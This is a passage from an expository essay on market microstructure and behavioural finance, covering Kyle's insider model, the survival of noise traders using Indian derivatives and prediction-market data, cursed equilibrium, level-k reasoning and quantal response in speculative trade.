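| 10 shares | 10 shares | 2 shares | $50 | 50 |
| 1 share | 1 share | 0.2 shares | $5 | 50 |

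The insider trades less when there is less noise to hide its orders, so those orders always account for half of the variance the market makers see. If the noise fell from 1,000 shares to 100 but the insider kept trading 100 shares per dollar, and the market makers knew it, the price would reveal 99% of the insider's information. The insider would then earn about $99 on average, compared with $500 from trading a tenth as much.

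As the noise shrinks to zero, so do the insider's profit and the market depth (the size of the order that moves the price by a dollar), but the information in the price stays the same as long as there is some noise. With no noise, the regression gives λ = 1/β, but the insider's best choice requires λ = 1/(2β). These conditions contradict each other, so there is no linear equilibrium in which the insider trades. A modeller can therefore treat a tiny amount of noise as zero when calculating profits, but not when calculating how much information prices contain.

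This assumes the insider gets the information for free. If it costs $100, the insider will buy it only if the average profit is at least that much, which requires noise of at least 20 shares. With less noise, nobody buys the information, so the price doesn't reflect it.

Adding noise does not make prices more volatile, because the insider trades more, which offsets the noise. Kyle notes that this would not hold if the insider were risk-averse.

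The price reveals half of the insider's information only if there is a single auction. Kyle extended the model to a series of auctions, in which the insider spreads orders over time. As the auctions become more frequent, information enters the price at a constant rate, and by the end of trading the price reveals all of it. If noise orders over the whole day have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, λ has to be one cent per share for the price to absorb the full variance of 100. Noise traders then lose λσ*u*², or $10,000, to the insider, twice as much as in the single auction.

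It is less clear whether a real market would settle into this pattern. An equilibrium is stable, roughly, if small departures from it correct themselves. Cetin and Larsen (2024), in *Is Kyle’s equilibrium model stable?*, proved that Kyle's equilibrium is stable with one or two rounds of trading but unstable with three or more, whatever the values of σ*v* and σ*u*.

### Noise that hides the insider but does not pay

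Kyle's noise traders hide the insider's orders and lose the money that the insider gains. *The Privacy Subsidy* (Nakamura, 2026) separates these two roles. Some cryptocurrency exchange designs protect users' privacy by adding random noise to the record of orders. An automated market maker could set its price from this noisy record but still have to fill the real orders.

If the added noise has a standard deviation of σ*ε*, the market maker's pricing rule treats it like more noise trading, and

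λ = σ*v* / (2√(σ*u*² + σ*ε*²)).

In the example, let the added noise have the same standard deviation as the noise traders' orders, 1,000 shares.

| | No added noise | Added noise of 1,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Price change per share (λ) | 0.50 cents | 0.35 cents |
| Insider's average profit | $5,000 | $7,071 |
| Noise traders' average profit | −$5,000 | −$3,536 |
| Market maker's average profit | $0 | −$3,536 |

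Both kinds of trader do better, at the expense of the people who fund the market maker. Nakamura calculates that if the exchange recovered this loss through a fee proportional to volume, and trading did not change, profits would return to $5,000 for the insider and −$5,000 for the noise traders. But a fee would also stop the insider from trading on small differences between *v* and *p*₀, and Nakamura does not solve for the resulting equilibrium.

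If there were no noise traders and only the added noise remained, the insider would still earn $5,000 on average, all of it from the market maker. A program that has to fill every order at its own price would keep losing money, but a human dealer would leave. Hiding the insider is therefore not enough to sustain trade when people can refuse to trade.

### Traders who react to prices

Kyle's noise traders ignore the price, but many real traders respond to a price rise by buying or selling. Such a rule makes little difference if everyone knows it. Suppose, in the single auction, one group always sells 100 shares for each dollar the price rises above $50. The market makers can work out how much this group will sell at any price and subtract it from the total, which leaves the same *x* + *u* as before, so the price and the insider's profit do not change. The group also breaks even on average,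 because it trades only on the price, which is already the best estimate of the asset's value.

Traders' reactions to prices matter more if the market makers cannot see how large those reactions are. *A Continuous-Time Kyle Model with Price-Responsive Traders* (Noh, 2026) adds two groups of traders whose positions the market makers have to infer from total orders. Momentum traders buy when the price rises, and contrarians sell. Both groups gradually unwind their positions, which also change at random. The model still includes some noise trading unrelated to prices, because the insider needs it to hide their own orders.

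Noh finds that when the reactions are weak, there is a single equilibrium close to Kyle's, provided the insider's trading rate is proportional to the gap between the value and the price. Noh also argues that a little momentum trading makes prices reveal information faster and lowers the insider's profit. This argument assumes that momentum traders' positions are correlated with the asset's true value, even after the market makers have taken everything they see into account. But the correlation starts at zero in the model and stays there without feedback, so the direction of the effect remains unproved.

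With strong reactions, a price rise can trigger purchases that push the price up further. Noh's proof that there is only one equilibrium then no longer works, so there could be several, though this does not show that there are. Noh also argues that there may be no equilibrium at all, because the market makers' uncertainty could grow without limit. This conflicts with an earlier result in the same paper that the uncertainty stays bounded for any bounded trading intensity, however strong the reactions.

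## Who noise traders are and whether they survive

In Kyle's example, the insider earns $5,000 on average only because the noise traders lose $5,000, and the model does not explain why they would come back for the next auction. If noise traders account for much real trading, either the same people must keep losing money or new people must keep replacing those who stop. Dow and Gorton conclude in their survey that who noise traders are, why they trade and how they persist are still open questions.

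### People who need cash

The retired couple selling shares to fix their roof have an obvious reason to trade, but Dow and Gorton doubt that such needs produce much trade in individual shares. For someone managing risk, one company's shares are a close substitute for another's. A person who needs cash can sell part of an index fund, which holds the whole market, and avoid a buyer who knows more about one company. Investors in such a fund earn the average return. Noise traders lose in the standard models because they are assumed to be unable to hold the whole market.

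This argument has exceptions. An employee who receives shares as pay may have most of their savings in one company and have to sell those particular shares.

### Fund managers who trade to look busy

In Dow and Gorton's *Noise Trading, Delegated Portfolio Management, and Economic Welfare* (1994), everyone is rational, including the people whose orders are noise. Investors hire managers who may be able to pick shares. A manager who searches for a mispriced share sometimes finds none, and the best course is then to do nothing. But clients cannot tell "actively doing nothing" from "simply doing nothing", so some managers buy shares they have no reason to prefer to others.

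The clients bear the cost of these trades, while people who trade to hedge benefit. With more noise, hedgers lose less to informed managers, so they hedge more. The extra hedging makes it worthwhile to employ more managers, some of whom also find nothing worth trading on and trade anyway. A small amount of hedging can therefore support a large amount of noise. Dow and Gorton find that this noise can make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

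The evidence for this account is indirect, because several other explanations also fit high turnover. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) cites a 1968 study by Michael Jensen in which stock-picking funds charged high fees and failed to beat the market. Managers who trade to look busy could produce such results, but so could managers who honestly try to beat the market and fail. *Noise trading and the management of operational risk* (2006) uses data on 118 traders at four investment banks to argue that a trade can be worthwhile even if it makes no profit, because it may bring information, speed up learning or strengthen relationships with other traders.

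### Individuals who trade on bad signals

The remaining candidates are people who trade on tips, fads or price patterns that they mistake for information. Losses alone don't distinguish them from hedgers, who also expect to lose a little. Detailed records from India make it easier to tell the two groups apart.

In *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, Patankar and Rath (2026) of SEBI, India's market regulator, studied 7.86 million people who traded share futures and options through 15 large brokers in the year to March 2026. The sample covers about 90% of all individuals who traded these contracts. After costs, 87.7% lost money. The group's total net loss was ₹917 billion (roughly $10 billion), or about ₹117,000 per trader. Fees and taxes came to about ₹249 billion, so the group would have lost heavily even without them.

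Across the whole market, individuals lost about ₹720 billion before costs on the positions they closed. Firms trading with their own money gained ₹440 billion, foreign investors gained ₹140 billion, and companies, mutual funds and partnerships shared another ₹140 billion. Firms and foreign investors that used trading algorithms made 99% of the profits in their two groups. Glosten and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of transfer, but the transfer does not prove that the winners knew more about the value of Indian shares. They may have profited from setting prices well and reacting quickly.

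Hedging explains little of this trading. About 35% of the people who traded in the two years to March 2026 owned no shares at the end. In the second of those years, 59% of trading in options on share indexes took place on the day the options expired. Individuals lost money on options in almost every quarter, whether the market rose or fell.

Patankar and Rath cite similar results from other countries. In a Brazilian study, 97% of people who day-traded index futures for more than 300 days lost money. Losses on ordinary shares are much smaller. French estimated that investors spent an average of 0.67% of the market's value each year trying to beat it.

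### Who loses in prediction markets

On Polymarket, a large prediction market, people trade tokens that pay a dollar if a stated event happens. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026. About 56% lost money, but the typical user spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2. About 9% lost more than $1,000, and 7% gained that much. Among the most active accounts, those with at least 1,000 trades, 33% lost more than $1,000 and 27% gained that much. Pew chose accounts that had recently traded on ten popular events, so the figures may not describe all users.

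Profits are far more concentrated. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) finds, from 588 million trades, that the top 1% of winning users took 76.5% of all profits. Successful users tended to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accepted the prices available. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* quotes research in which automated traders picked the right side only 49.9% of the time but were the only group to make money, earning $133 million. These winners resemble Treynor's market maker more than an insider, and Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners.

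If a fixed group of poor bettors paid for these profits, the people who repeatedly make the worst kinds of bet should lose the most. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for such a group among buyers of tokens priced below 10 cents. These tokens lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent if held to the end, though the margin of error includes zero. Weighting each event equally turns the average return into a gain of 4.1%. Habitual buyers of these tokens did about as well as other buyers. Losses also appeared at every level of experience, so beginners alone do not account for them.

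### Friedman's argument

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that people who trade badly cannot influence prices for long. To push prices away from an asset's value, they must on average buy when the price is high and sell when it is low, so they lose money to traders with better judgement and eventually disappear. Economists call this the market selection argument.

The argument that noise traders will not survive assumes that traders who know better will bet heavily against them. De Long and colleagues challenge this assumption. An investor who buys an underpriced share may have to sell it before the price recovers, and by then noise traders may have become even more pessimistic and pushed the price lower. Fear of this loss limits how much the investor buys.

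### How noise traders can earn more

Their model has two assets that pay the same certain dividend. Anyone can exchange the safe asset for a fixed amount of cash at any time, but the unsafe asset is in fixed supply and its owners have to find a buyer. People live for two periods, buying assets when young and selling them when old. A fraction μ of them are noise traders, who overestimate the unsafe asset's next price by ρ, and the rest are rational. Each generation's ρ is a new random draw with mean ρ\* and standard deviation σ_ρ.

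If *V* is the value of the dividends, *r* is the interest rate and γ measures risk aversion, the unsafe asset's price is

*p* = *V* + μ(ρ − ρ\*)/(1 + *r*) + μρ\*/*r* − 2γμ²σ*ρ*² / [*r*(1 + *r*)²].

For example, suppose both assets pay $5 a period and the interest rate is 5%, so *V* is $100. Half of the traders are noise traders, ρ\* and σ*ρ* are both $1, γ is 3, and there is one unit of the unsafe asset per person.

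| Term | What it measures | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | Value of the dividends | $100 |
| μ(ρ − ρ\*)/(1 + *r*) | How optimistic this generation is compared with the average | Zero on average, with a standard deviation of 48 cents |
| μρ\*/*r* | Noise traders' average optimism | +$10.00 |
| −2γμ²σ*ρ*² / [*r*(1 + *r*)²] | Compensation for the risk that opinion will change | −$27.21 |

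The average price is $82.79, although everyone knows what the dividends will be. The only risk comes from the opinions of the next generation of noise traders.

At that price, a unit of the unsafe asset earns 86 cents more per period than the same money in the safe asset. Noise traders hold an average of 1.37 units because they are optimistic, while rational traders hold 0.63. The extra holdings earn noise traders about 63 cents more per period. But they buy most when other noise traders are also buying and the price is high, and this bad timing costs them about 37 cents, leaving them about 26 cents ahead of rational traders.

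Noise traders are still worse off than rational traders, because their extra return does not make up for the extra risk. Calculated with the true probabilities, the guaranteed payment a noise trader would need to be equally well off is another 74 cents per period. Rational traders are better off than they would be without noise traders, because they can still hold only the safe asset but now have another choice. People who own the unsafe asset when noise traders first arrive lose money, because its price falls from $100 to about $83.

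Noise traders earn more only if they are moderately optimistic on average. In the example, their average optimism, ρ\*, must be between 44 cents and $2.28. Below that range, they hold too little of the unsafe asset to make up for their bad timing, and above it, they push the price too high. The result also requires strong risk aversion. A reward of 86 cents for a risk of 48 cents is several times what stock markets have typically paid for the same risk over a year. Uncertain dividends make it easier for optimists to earn more, but part of their extra return is then ordinary compensation for holding a risky asset.

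Closed-end funds provide some evidence for the mechanism. Such a fund owns a portfolio of shares, and its investors can usually get their money back only by selling their stake to someone else. The fund's price often differs from the value of its portfolio, and the gap tends to narrow when the fund announces that investors will be able to redeem their stakes directly. This fits the model, because investors no longer risk having to sell when other people are pessimistic. De Long and colleagues admit that the model does not explain why investors don't break up such funds as soon as the price falls below the value of the portfolio.

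In De Long and colleagues' model, whether noise traders survive depends on how newcomers choose a strategy. If newcomers copy the strategy with the higher recent return and dividends are uncertain, the expected share of noise traders stays above some minimum in the long run. If they also take risk into account, that share shrinks toward zero. De Long and colleagues add that a high average return can reflect a small chance of great wealth and a large chance of poverty. Traders in the model live for only two periods, so it doesn't show what happens to a trader's wealth over many bets.

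### When markets select for accurate beliefs

Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied this problem in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). Suppose traders live indefinitely, are equally patient and can insure against every possible event, and the total amount available to consume is bounded. Each trader buys consumption for each possible future until its benefit matches its price. Comparing two traders in the same future gives

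*U*₁′(*c*₁) / *U*₂′(*c*₂) = constant × *p*₂(history) / *p*₁(history),

where *U*′ is the benefit of slightly more consumption and *p*(history) is the probability that the trader originally gave to everything that has happened. If trader 1's beliefs are persistently less accurate, the right side grows without limit. Since trader 2 cannot consume more than the total, trader 1's consumption must shrink toward zero. This happens however risk-averse either trader is.

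Suppose two traders start with equal wealth and bet repeatedly on a fair coin. Trader 2 knows that it is fair, while trader 1 thinks heads has a 60% chance. If both have logarithmic utility, each trader's consumption is proportional to the probability they gave to the flips that occurred. Each pair of one head and one tail therefore multiplies trader 1's consumption relative to trader 2's by (0.6 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.96. After 50 heads and 50 tails, trader 1 consumes 13% as much as trader 2.

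Blume and Easley also show that this selection can fail when people cannot insure against everything. For instance, a trader who overestimates returns may save more and grow richer despite making worse bets. The traders in De Long and colleagues' model cannot make contracts with people who are not yet born, so Blume and Easley's result for complete markets does not apply to them.

Selection by wealth also works poorly on people who earn wages. Trader 1 has only a fixed stake, but an Indian option trader can lose this year's savings and return next year with new ones. About three-quarters of the traders for whom Patankar and Rath had income data declared less than ₹500,000 a year. They can keep adding noise to the market without ever accumulating wealth.

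### Why losing traders do not all stop

Traders can leave a market without running out of money if they notice that trading does not pay, as the traders in Fudenberg and Levine's model eventually do. But real traders do not always know what they would have earned by not trading, for example if they sell a portfolio and stop following its price.

Even a trader who makes the comparison may need a long time to reach a conclusion. Suppose a naive agent 1 in the Milgrom–Stokey bet faces a rational agent 2, who accepts only after learning "2 or 3". The bet goes ahead only at *x* = 2 and *x* = 3, so agent 1 wins a third of the time and loses an average of 33 cents per bet. Despite this very large disadvantage, agent 1 has a 21% chance of being level or ahead after ten bets, and a 4% chance after thirty.

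With shares, the evidence accumulates far more slowly. Suppose an investor trails the market by French's 0.67% a year on average, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average shortfall would take about 900 years to reach twice its standard error. If fund managers trade to look busy, their clients have the same difficulty detecting the loss, and the managers collect their fees in the meantime.

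New entrants also keep the supply of noise traders from running out. Of the 9.6 million individuals who traded share derivatives in India in the year to March 2024, 4.3 million were doing so for the first time. Two years later, 2.1 million joined, and 4.6 million of the previous year's traders did not trade. The total fell by 18% from the year before, as we would expect from both Friedman's argument and Fudenberg and Levine's. But India had also raised taxes on these trades and tightened the rules, so learning may not be the main reason.

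Traders who stayed did no better than newcomers. In the year to March 2026, 87.8% of new traders and 87.7% of regular traders lost money. Outlook Money describes a companion SEBI study in which about 91% of first-year traders lost money, compared with over 95% of those who had traded for at least four years in a row. In Lubensky and Smith's model, by contrast, the less skilled drop out and the remaining traders are better than average.

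Slow feedback cannot easily explain why traders continue after repeated losses. Lokmat Times (2024) reported that more than 75% of loss-makers in a SEBI study carried on after consecutive years of losses. According to a later SEBI press release on TaxGuru (2026), about 90% of traders who continued after losing money two years in a row lost again the following year. Those who continued may have believed their luck would change, or valued something other than the average return.

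Fudenberg and Levine mention the "joy of betting on the horses" as a reason trade might continue. People who trade for fun have no mistake to correct, provided they know what it costs. Enjoyment could explain the typical Polymarket user's loss of less than $2 in six weeks. It is a less convincing explanation for the average loss of ₹117,000 a year in India, where most of the traders with income data earned less than ₹500,000.

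## Traders who ignore what others' actions reveal

Some traders have real information about an asset and use it sensibly, but forget that the person on the other side may have information too. This can lead them to trade too much, even if they don't place orders at random or enjoy the gamble. Because their mistake is systematic, a modeller can predict when they will trade and in which direction.

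Bidders in auctions make a mistake of this kind. When several companies bid for the same oil field, each with its own estimate of the reserves, the most optimistic tends to win. Winning is therefore a sign that the estimate was too high, and companies that overlook this pay too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. In *Cursed Equilibrium*, Eyster and Rabin (2005) extended the idea to other situations in which people have private information.

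### Cursed equilibrium

Agents in a cursed equilibrium know how often other people take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures this cursedness. The agent puts weight 1 − χ on the truth and weight χ on the idea that other people act in the same average way whatever their information. After someone accepts an offer, the agent's belief is therefore

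new belief = (1 − χ) × (belief implied by Bayes' rule) + χ × (belief before the acceptance).

A rational agent has a χ of 0. An agent with a χ of 1 is fully cursed and learns nothing from what others do.

Eyster and Rabin give the example of a used car with a fixed price of $1,000. Half of these cars are lemons, worth nothing to anyone. The rest are worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which kind the car is, and so sells only lemons. A cursed buyer thinks a car for sale has a χ/2 chance of being good, and so values it at $1,500 × χ. If χ is above 2/3, the buyer pays $1,000 for a worthless car.

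Unlike noise traders, cursed traders respond to their own information. They satisfy premise 4 of the no-trade theorem, since they interpret their own signals correctly. But premise 6 fails, because trade between cursed traders is never common knowledge, as Eyster and Rabin prove. If both sides accepted at every signal linked through the meet, their acceptance would reveal nothing, so ignoring it would be no mistake and the usual theorem would apply. Cursed traders therefore trade only if at least one of them would have refused at another linked signal. Agents with different priors can trade without meeting this condition. In the example of the two coins, they trade however the coins land.

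### The Milgrom–Stokey bet with cursed agents

Suppose both agents in the Milgrom–Stokey bet are cursed to the same degree. After learning "3 or 4", agent 1 thinks the chance of winning is 2/3. If agent 2 accepts only after "2 or 3", a rational agent 1 would infer that *x* is 3 and lower this to 1/2. A cursed agent 1 ends up in between:

(1 − χ) × 1/2 + χ × 2/3 = 1/2 + χ/6.

This is above one half for any χ above zero, so agent 1 accepts, expecting to gain χ/3 dollars per bet. Agent 2 reasons the same way, and the bet goes ahead at *x* = 3.

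After learning "1 or 2", agent 1 starts from a 5/9 chance, which Bayes' rule would lower to 1/4. The cursed belief is (1 − χ) × 1/4 + χ × 5/9, which exceeds one half only if χ is above 9/11, or about 0.82. Above that level, the agents bet at *x* = 2, 3 and 4, just as the naive agents do in Milgrom and Stokey's example.

If each bet costs 5 cents, cursed agents accept only if χ/3 is more than 5 cents, so χ has to be above 0.15. Below that level they stop betting altogether. The same cost only makes rational agents who face random agents bet less often, because their gains from the random agents are real. Cursed agents expect a gain at *x* = 3, but on average they get none, since each side wins half the time.

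Real gains and losses occur when cursed and rational agents meet. A fully cursed agent 2 accepts at every signal except *x* = 1. A rational agent 1 who knows this accepts only after "3 or 4" and gains an average of 10 cents per meeting, all at agent 2's expense. Agent 1 could gain 15 cents from someone known to accept every bet. The cursed agent loses less because refusing at *x* = 1 makes it unprofitable for agent 1 to accept after "1 or 2".

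### Level-k reasoning

Level-k models limit how many steps of reasoning people take. A level-0 agent acts without thinking about the other side, and modellers usually assume it picks at random. A level-1 agent chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 agent chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy model, agents respond to a mixture of all the levels below their own. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) traces level-k models to work by Nagel and by Stahl and Wilson in the mid-1990s, and the cognitive hierarchy model to Camerer, Ho and Chong in 2004.

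In *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) match these levels to the Milgrom–Stokey bet. Level 1 is the naive agent, who thinks the other side accepts at random and so learns nothing from an acceptance. Level 2 is the agent with one step of sophistication. At level 3, agent 1 expects agent 2 to accept only after "2 or 3", concludes that *x* must be 3, and is indifferent to the bet. Three levels are therefore enough to reach the rational answer in this bet. Crawford and colleagues report that most people in experiments use between one and three levels.

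The level-0 agent is a noise trader, but usually exists only in the level-1 agent's mind. A market with no random traders could still have plenty of trade because people imagine that others are trading randomly.

Level-1 and fully cursed agents make the same choices in the bet, but they make different mistakes. Fully cursed agents know how often the other side accepts, while level-1 agents misjudge even that. The difference matters when people choose their own prices. In auctions where bidders know exactly what the object is worth to them, other people's information is irrelevant, so cursed bidders behave like rational ones. Yet people in experiments often overbid in these auctions too. Crawford and Iriberri (2007) show that a level-k model can explain both this overbidding and the winner's curse.

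### Quantal response equilibrium

Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, allows for mistakes of a less systematic kind. People choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and they correctly anticipate how often others will err. In the usual version, an agent who expects to gain *G* dollars by accepting does so with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λ*G*)).

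If λ is zero, the agent tosses a coin, like a random noise trader. As λ grows, mistakes become rarer, and costly ones disappear fastest.

When λ is 10, agents are 2.7 times as likely to choose an option as the alternative if it is worth ten cents more. They then accept the bet 71% of the time after their strong signal ("3 or 4" for agent 1), 27% after their weak one ("1 or 2"), and 17% when they know they have only a one-in-five chance of winning. Because agents sometimes accept bad bets, accepting after a strong signal is profitable.

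| Agents | Believed chance of winning after "3 or 4" | The bet goes ahead at | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursed with χ above 0.82, or level 1 | 2/3 | *x* = 2, 3, 4 | 50% |
| Cursed with χ between 0 and 0.82 | 1/2 + χ/6 | *x* = 3 | 10% |
| Level 2 | 2/3 | *x* = 3 | 10% |
| Level 3 | 1/2 | *x* = 3 at most | 10% at most |
| Quantal response with λ = 10 | 61% | every signal | 15% |

Partly cursed agents and level-2 agents make the same choices in this bet, so observing those choices cannot distinguish them. Charging a fee could. At 20 cents per bet, a level-2 agent would still accept, but a cursed agent would accept only with a χ above 0.6. Quantal response is easier to recognise, because it leads agents to sometimes accept a bet that they know they will probably lose, which cursed and level-2 agents never do. Eyster and Rabin consider cursedness and random error complementary,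 and they allow for random mistakes when they estimate χ from experiments.

### A market of cursed traders

With Dimitri Vayanos, Eyster and Rabin later applied cursedness to a market in which many people trade one risky asset. Each trader sees a private signal and the price. A fully cursed trader uses the price only as the cost of a share and buys

(expected payoff given the signal − price) / (risk aversion × variance of the payoff given the signal).

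A partly cursed trader uses weighted averages for the expectation and the variance, with weight χ on the values that ignore what the price reveals and 1 − χ on the rational values.

Suppose the asset pays $50 + ε + ζ, where ε and ζ each have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1. Nobody can learn ζ in advance. Each trader's signal is ε plus a personal error, also with a standard deviation of $1. Half of the variation in a signal is error, so a fully cursed trader with a signal of *s* expects a payoff of $50 + *s*/2. Nobody needs to hold the asset on average, so the price settles at the average of these expectations. With a risk aversion of 0.01, each trader buys

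(own signal − average signal) / 0.03 shares.

If the average signal is $1, the price is $50.50. A trader with a signal of $2 expects a share to be worth $51 and buys 33 shares, while a trader with a signal of zero expects $50 and sells 33, and neither considers why the other is willing to trade.

In a large market the personal errors cancel out, so an average signal of $1 means that the asset is worth about $51. The price has moved only halfway to that value, and on average it will rise further. Eyster and colleagues find that prices underreact to private information whenever traders are cursed. Their model has no noise traders, yet the price still reflects some of what traders know, which answers one of the questions Milgrom and Stokey found disturbing.

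Volume per trader grows with the size of the market. With two traders, each signal makes up half of the average, so neither can be far from it. As more people join, each signal has less effect on the price, but the trader who received it still relies on it just as much. In this example, volume per trader never rises more than about 41% above its level with two traders. Because it does not shrink either, total volume grows roughly in proportion to the number of traders.

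### Ignoring information and dismissing it

Traders who look down on other people's information behave differently. Suppose they read the average signal correctly from the price, but think everyone else's signals are half as precise as they are. Eyster and colleagues call such traders dismissive. In the same example, the average number of shares that each person buys or sells is:

| Number of traders | Cursed: shares per trader | Cursed: total | Dismissive: shares per trader | Dismissive: total |
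|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.8 | 38 | 8.1 | 16 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 252 | 5.0 | 50 |
| 100 | 26.5 | 2,646 | 0.8 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 26.6 | 26,583 | 0.1 | 79 |

A dismissive trader thinks other traders' signals are mediocre, but realises that a thousand of them together are more informative than one good signal of their own. In a large market, such traders therefore all rely on the price and disagree about almost nothing. Eyster and colleagues show that the same is true of overconfident traders, who overrate their own signals, unless they are also cursed.

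Volume per trader stays above zero in two exceptional cases. Traders who dismiss other people's signals as pure noise trade exactly as much as fully cursed ones. Volume also persists if people think everyone else's errors are correlated, because averaging would not remove a shared error. Eyster and colleagues consider both assumptions rather strong. The second seems less far-fetched than they suggest, since investors who think a mania has gripped the market believe something very similar.

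Publishing everyone's signals would distinguish between the two explanations. Cursed traders would stop trading because they could no longer overlook what others know, while dismissive traders would trade as before because they had already inferred the average signal and discounted it. The contrast is less clear when people also need to hedge. Publication then makes rational traders trade more, because they no longer fear adverse selection. Slightly cursed traders also trade more, but those who are nearly fully cursed still trade less.

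The model has only one round of trading, so it gives no annual turnover to compare with French's figures. In an earlier version of the paper, Eyster and colleagues acknowledge that extending the model to many periods is difficult. The original definition of cursedness has a related weakness, because it assumes that people underestimate how others respond to private signals but fully understand how others respond to earlier moves that only those others saw. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) has since extended the theory to games with several stages.

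### Adding rational traders

A few rational traders can increase trading volume in such a market. They know the price has not moved far enough, so they buy after it rises and sell after it falls, and the cursed traders take the other side.

Suppose a rational trader joins a very large version of the market above when the average signal is $1. This trader infers the average signal from the price and buys 50 shares at $50.50. Averaged over all possible values of ε, a rational newcomer trades 40 shares and a cursed trader trades 27. Replacing a fifth of the cursed traders with rational ones raises total volume by about 5%. As more are replaced, the price becomes more accurate and volume falls, reaching zero when everyone is rational.

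The rational traders' profits come from the cursed ones. In the earlier version of their paper, Eyster and colleagues find that cursed traders with more precise signals trade more, and can end up worse off than those with less precise signals because they take too much risk.

Real speculators may not know how much reasoning has already gone into a price. In *Informed speculation with k-level reasoning* (Zhou, 2022), speculators take *k* steps to infer information from prices, and they may follow a price trend or trade against it depending on *k*. *Speculating on Higher Order Beliefs* draws on more than twenty years of surveys in which some investors have reason to buy into a stock market they consider overvalued. The paper explains this with a level-k model in which some speculators wrongly believe that less sophisticated investors are moving prices. Their attempts to profit make prices overreact,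 whereas cursed traders make prices underreact, so limited reasoning can cause either error.

### Whether losses would teach them

People who keep making the same mistake should eventually notice, as the traders in Fudenberg and Levine's model do.

How soon traders notice their mistake depends on how cursed they are. Fully cursed agents who accept the Milgrom–Stokey bet after "1 or 2" expect to win 56% of the time but win only 25%, which should become obvious after about ten bets. With a χ of 0.3, agents bet only at *x* = 3, where they expect to win 55% of the time but win half. That gap would take about 400 bets to reach two standard errors, or about 4,000 meetings, since they bet in only a tenth of them. They also break even before costs, so their results would show no loss. In a market where everyone is equally cursed, traders take needless risks but on average also lose no money to each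 other.

Eyster and Rabin describe experiments on learning with mixed results. In one, by Ball, Bazerman and Carroll, people bid for a company whose value to its owner was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and which was worth 50% more to the bidder. The owner accepted any bid above the company's value to him, so a successful bid of 0.60 bought a company worth on average 0.30 to the owner and 0.45 to the bidder. Any positive bid therefore loses money on average, so a rational bidder offers nothing, while a fully cursed bidder offers 0.375. The participants played 20 times and learned their result after each round, but their average bid fell only from 0.57 to 0.55.

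Experience helped more in an auction experiment by Avery and Kagel. The value of χ that best fitted the bids was 1.48 for beginners and 0.63 for people who had taken part in 25 auctions. Since χ cannot exceed 1 in the theory, the beginners and the people who bid 0.57 for the company must have been making other mistakes as well.

Eyster and Rabin also suggest how full cursedness could last. If each new generation of bidders could look up past bids, but not what earlier bidders knew or what the objects turned out to be worth, they would learn how often people bid each amount but not why. This fits a sealed auction better than a stock market, where everyone can see what happens to a share after they buy it. Eyster and Rabin doubted that a similar story would support partial cursedness, and they defend the theory mainly on the grounds that it fits the data. Miettinen (2009), in *The Partially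 Cursed and the Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium*, later proved that partial cursedness is equivalent to a special case of a theory by Philippe Jehiel, in which people group other people's situations and know only the average behaviour in each group.

Crawford and colleagues largely accept the objection. They agree that people who have played enough similar games tend to reach equilibrium, and they offer level-k models mainly for situations with few precedents. A newcomer to Indian share options is in that situation, unlike a professional trader with ten years' experience.

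Even professionals can know they are losing money without knowing why. Eyster and colleagues cite Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys*, in which the president of a $9 billion hedge fund knew the fund had a $300 million problem. Stock exchanges had adopted complicated fees that tempted investors to trade in ways that faster traders could exploit, and the investors had not asked why the exchanges would do this. Eyster and colleagues also describe a model by Vives and Yang in which traders can pay to interpret prices more accurately. If the cost is high enough, traders may knowingly go on neglecting part of what prices reveal.

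## When traders only believe that others are irrational

Cursed traders overlook what the other side knows. A trader who avoids this mistake may still give less weight to the other side's acceptance of a trade, because the person who accepted might be irrational. Premises 4 and 5 of the no-trade theorem can therefore hold while premise 6 fails. Milgrom and Stokey obtain premise 6 by assuming that agents know each other to be rational, know that the others know it, and so on. Without that assumption, speculative trade can occur even when every trader is rational.

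### Suspicion without noise traders

When each agent in the Milgrom–Stokey bet was random with probability ε, a rational agent 1 who had learned "3 or 4" expected to gain ε / (1 + 2ε) dollars per accepted bet. That expectation depends only on what agent 1 believes about agent 2. Suppose both agents are in fact rational and slightly risk-averse, but each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is random. At *x* = 3 both accept, each expecting to gain 8.3 cents. The bet goes ahead in 10% of meetings, though it never would if their rationality were common knowledge. Neither agent gains anything on average, because there is no random agent to lose money to them.

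If one person in ten really is random, 81% of meetings are between two rational agents, whose suspicions of each other are reasonable but wrong. If nobody is random, the agents have a false belief about people in general. The agents make the same choices in both cases.

Gizatulina and Hellman show that trade becomes acceptable to both sides if at least one of them sees a slight chance that the other is irrational. Suppose agent 1 is sure that agent 2 is rational, but knows that agent 2 sees a 10% chance that agent 1 is random. If a rational agent 1 always refused, agent 2 would assume that anyone who accepted was random, and would accept even after learning "4 or 5". Agent 1 could then profit by accepting after "3 or 4". But if agent 1 always did so, agent 2 would refuse after "4 or 5", and the profit would disappear. In equilibrium, with a tiny cost of betting, agent 1 accepts about 6% of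 the time after "3 or 4", and the bet goes ahead in about one meeting in 180.

### Nearly common knowledge

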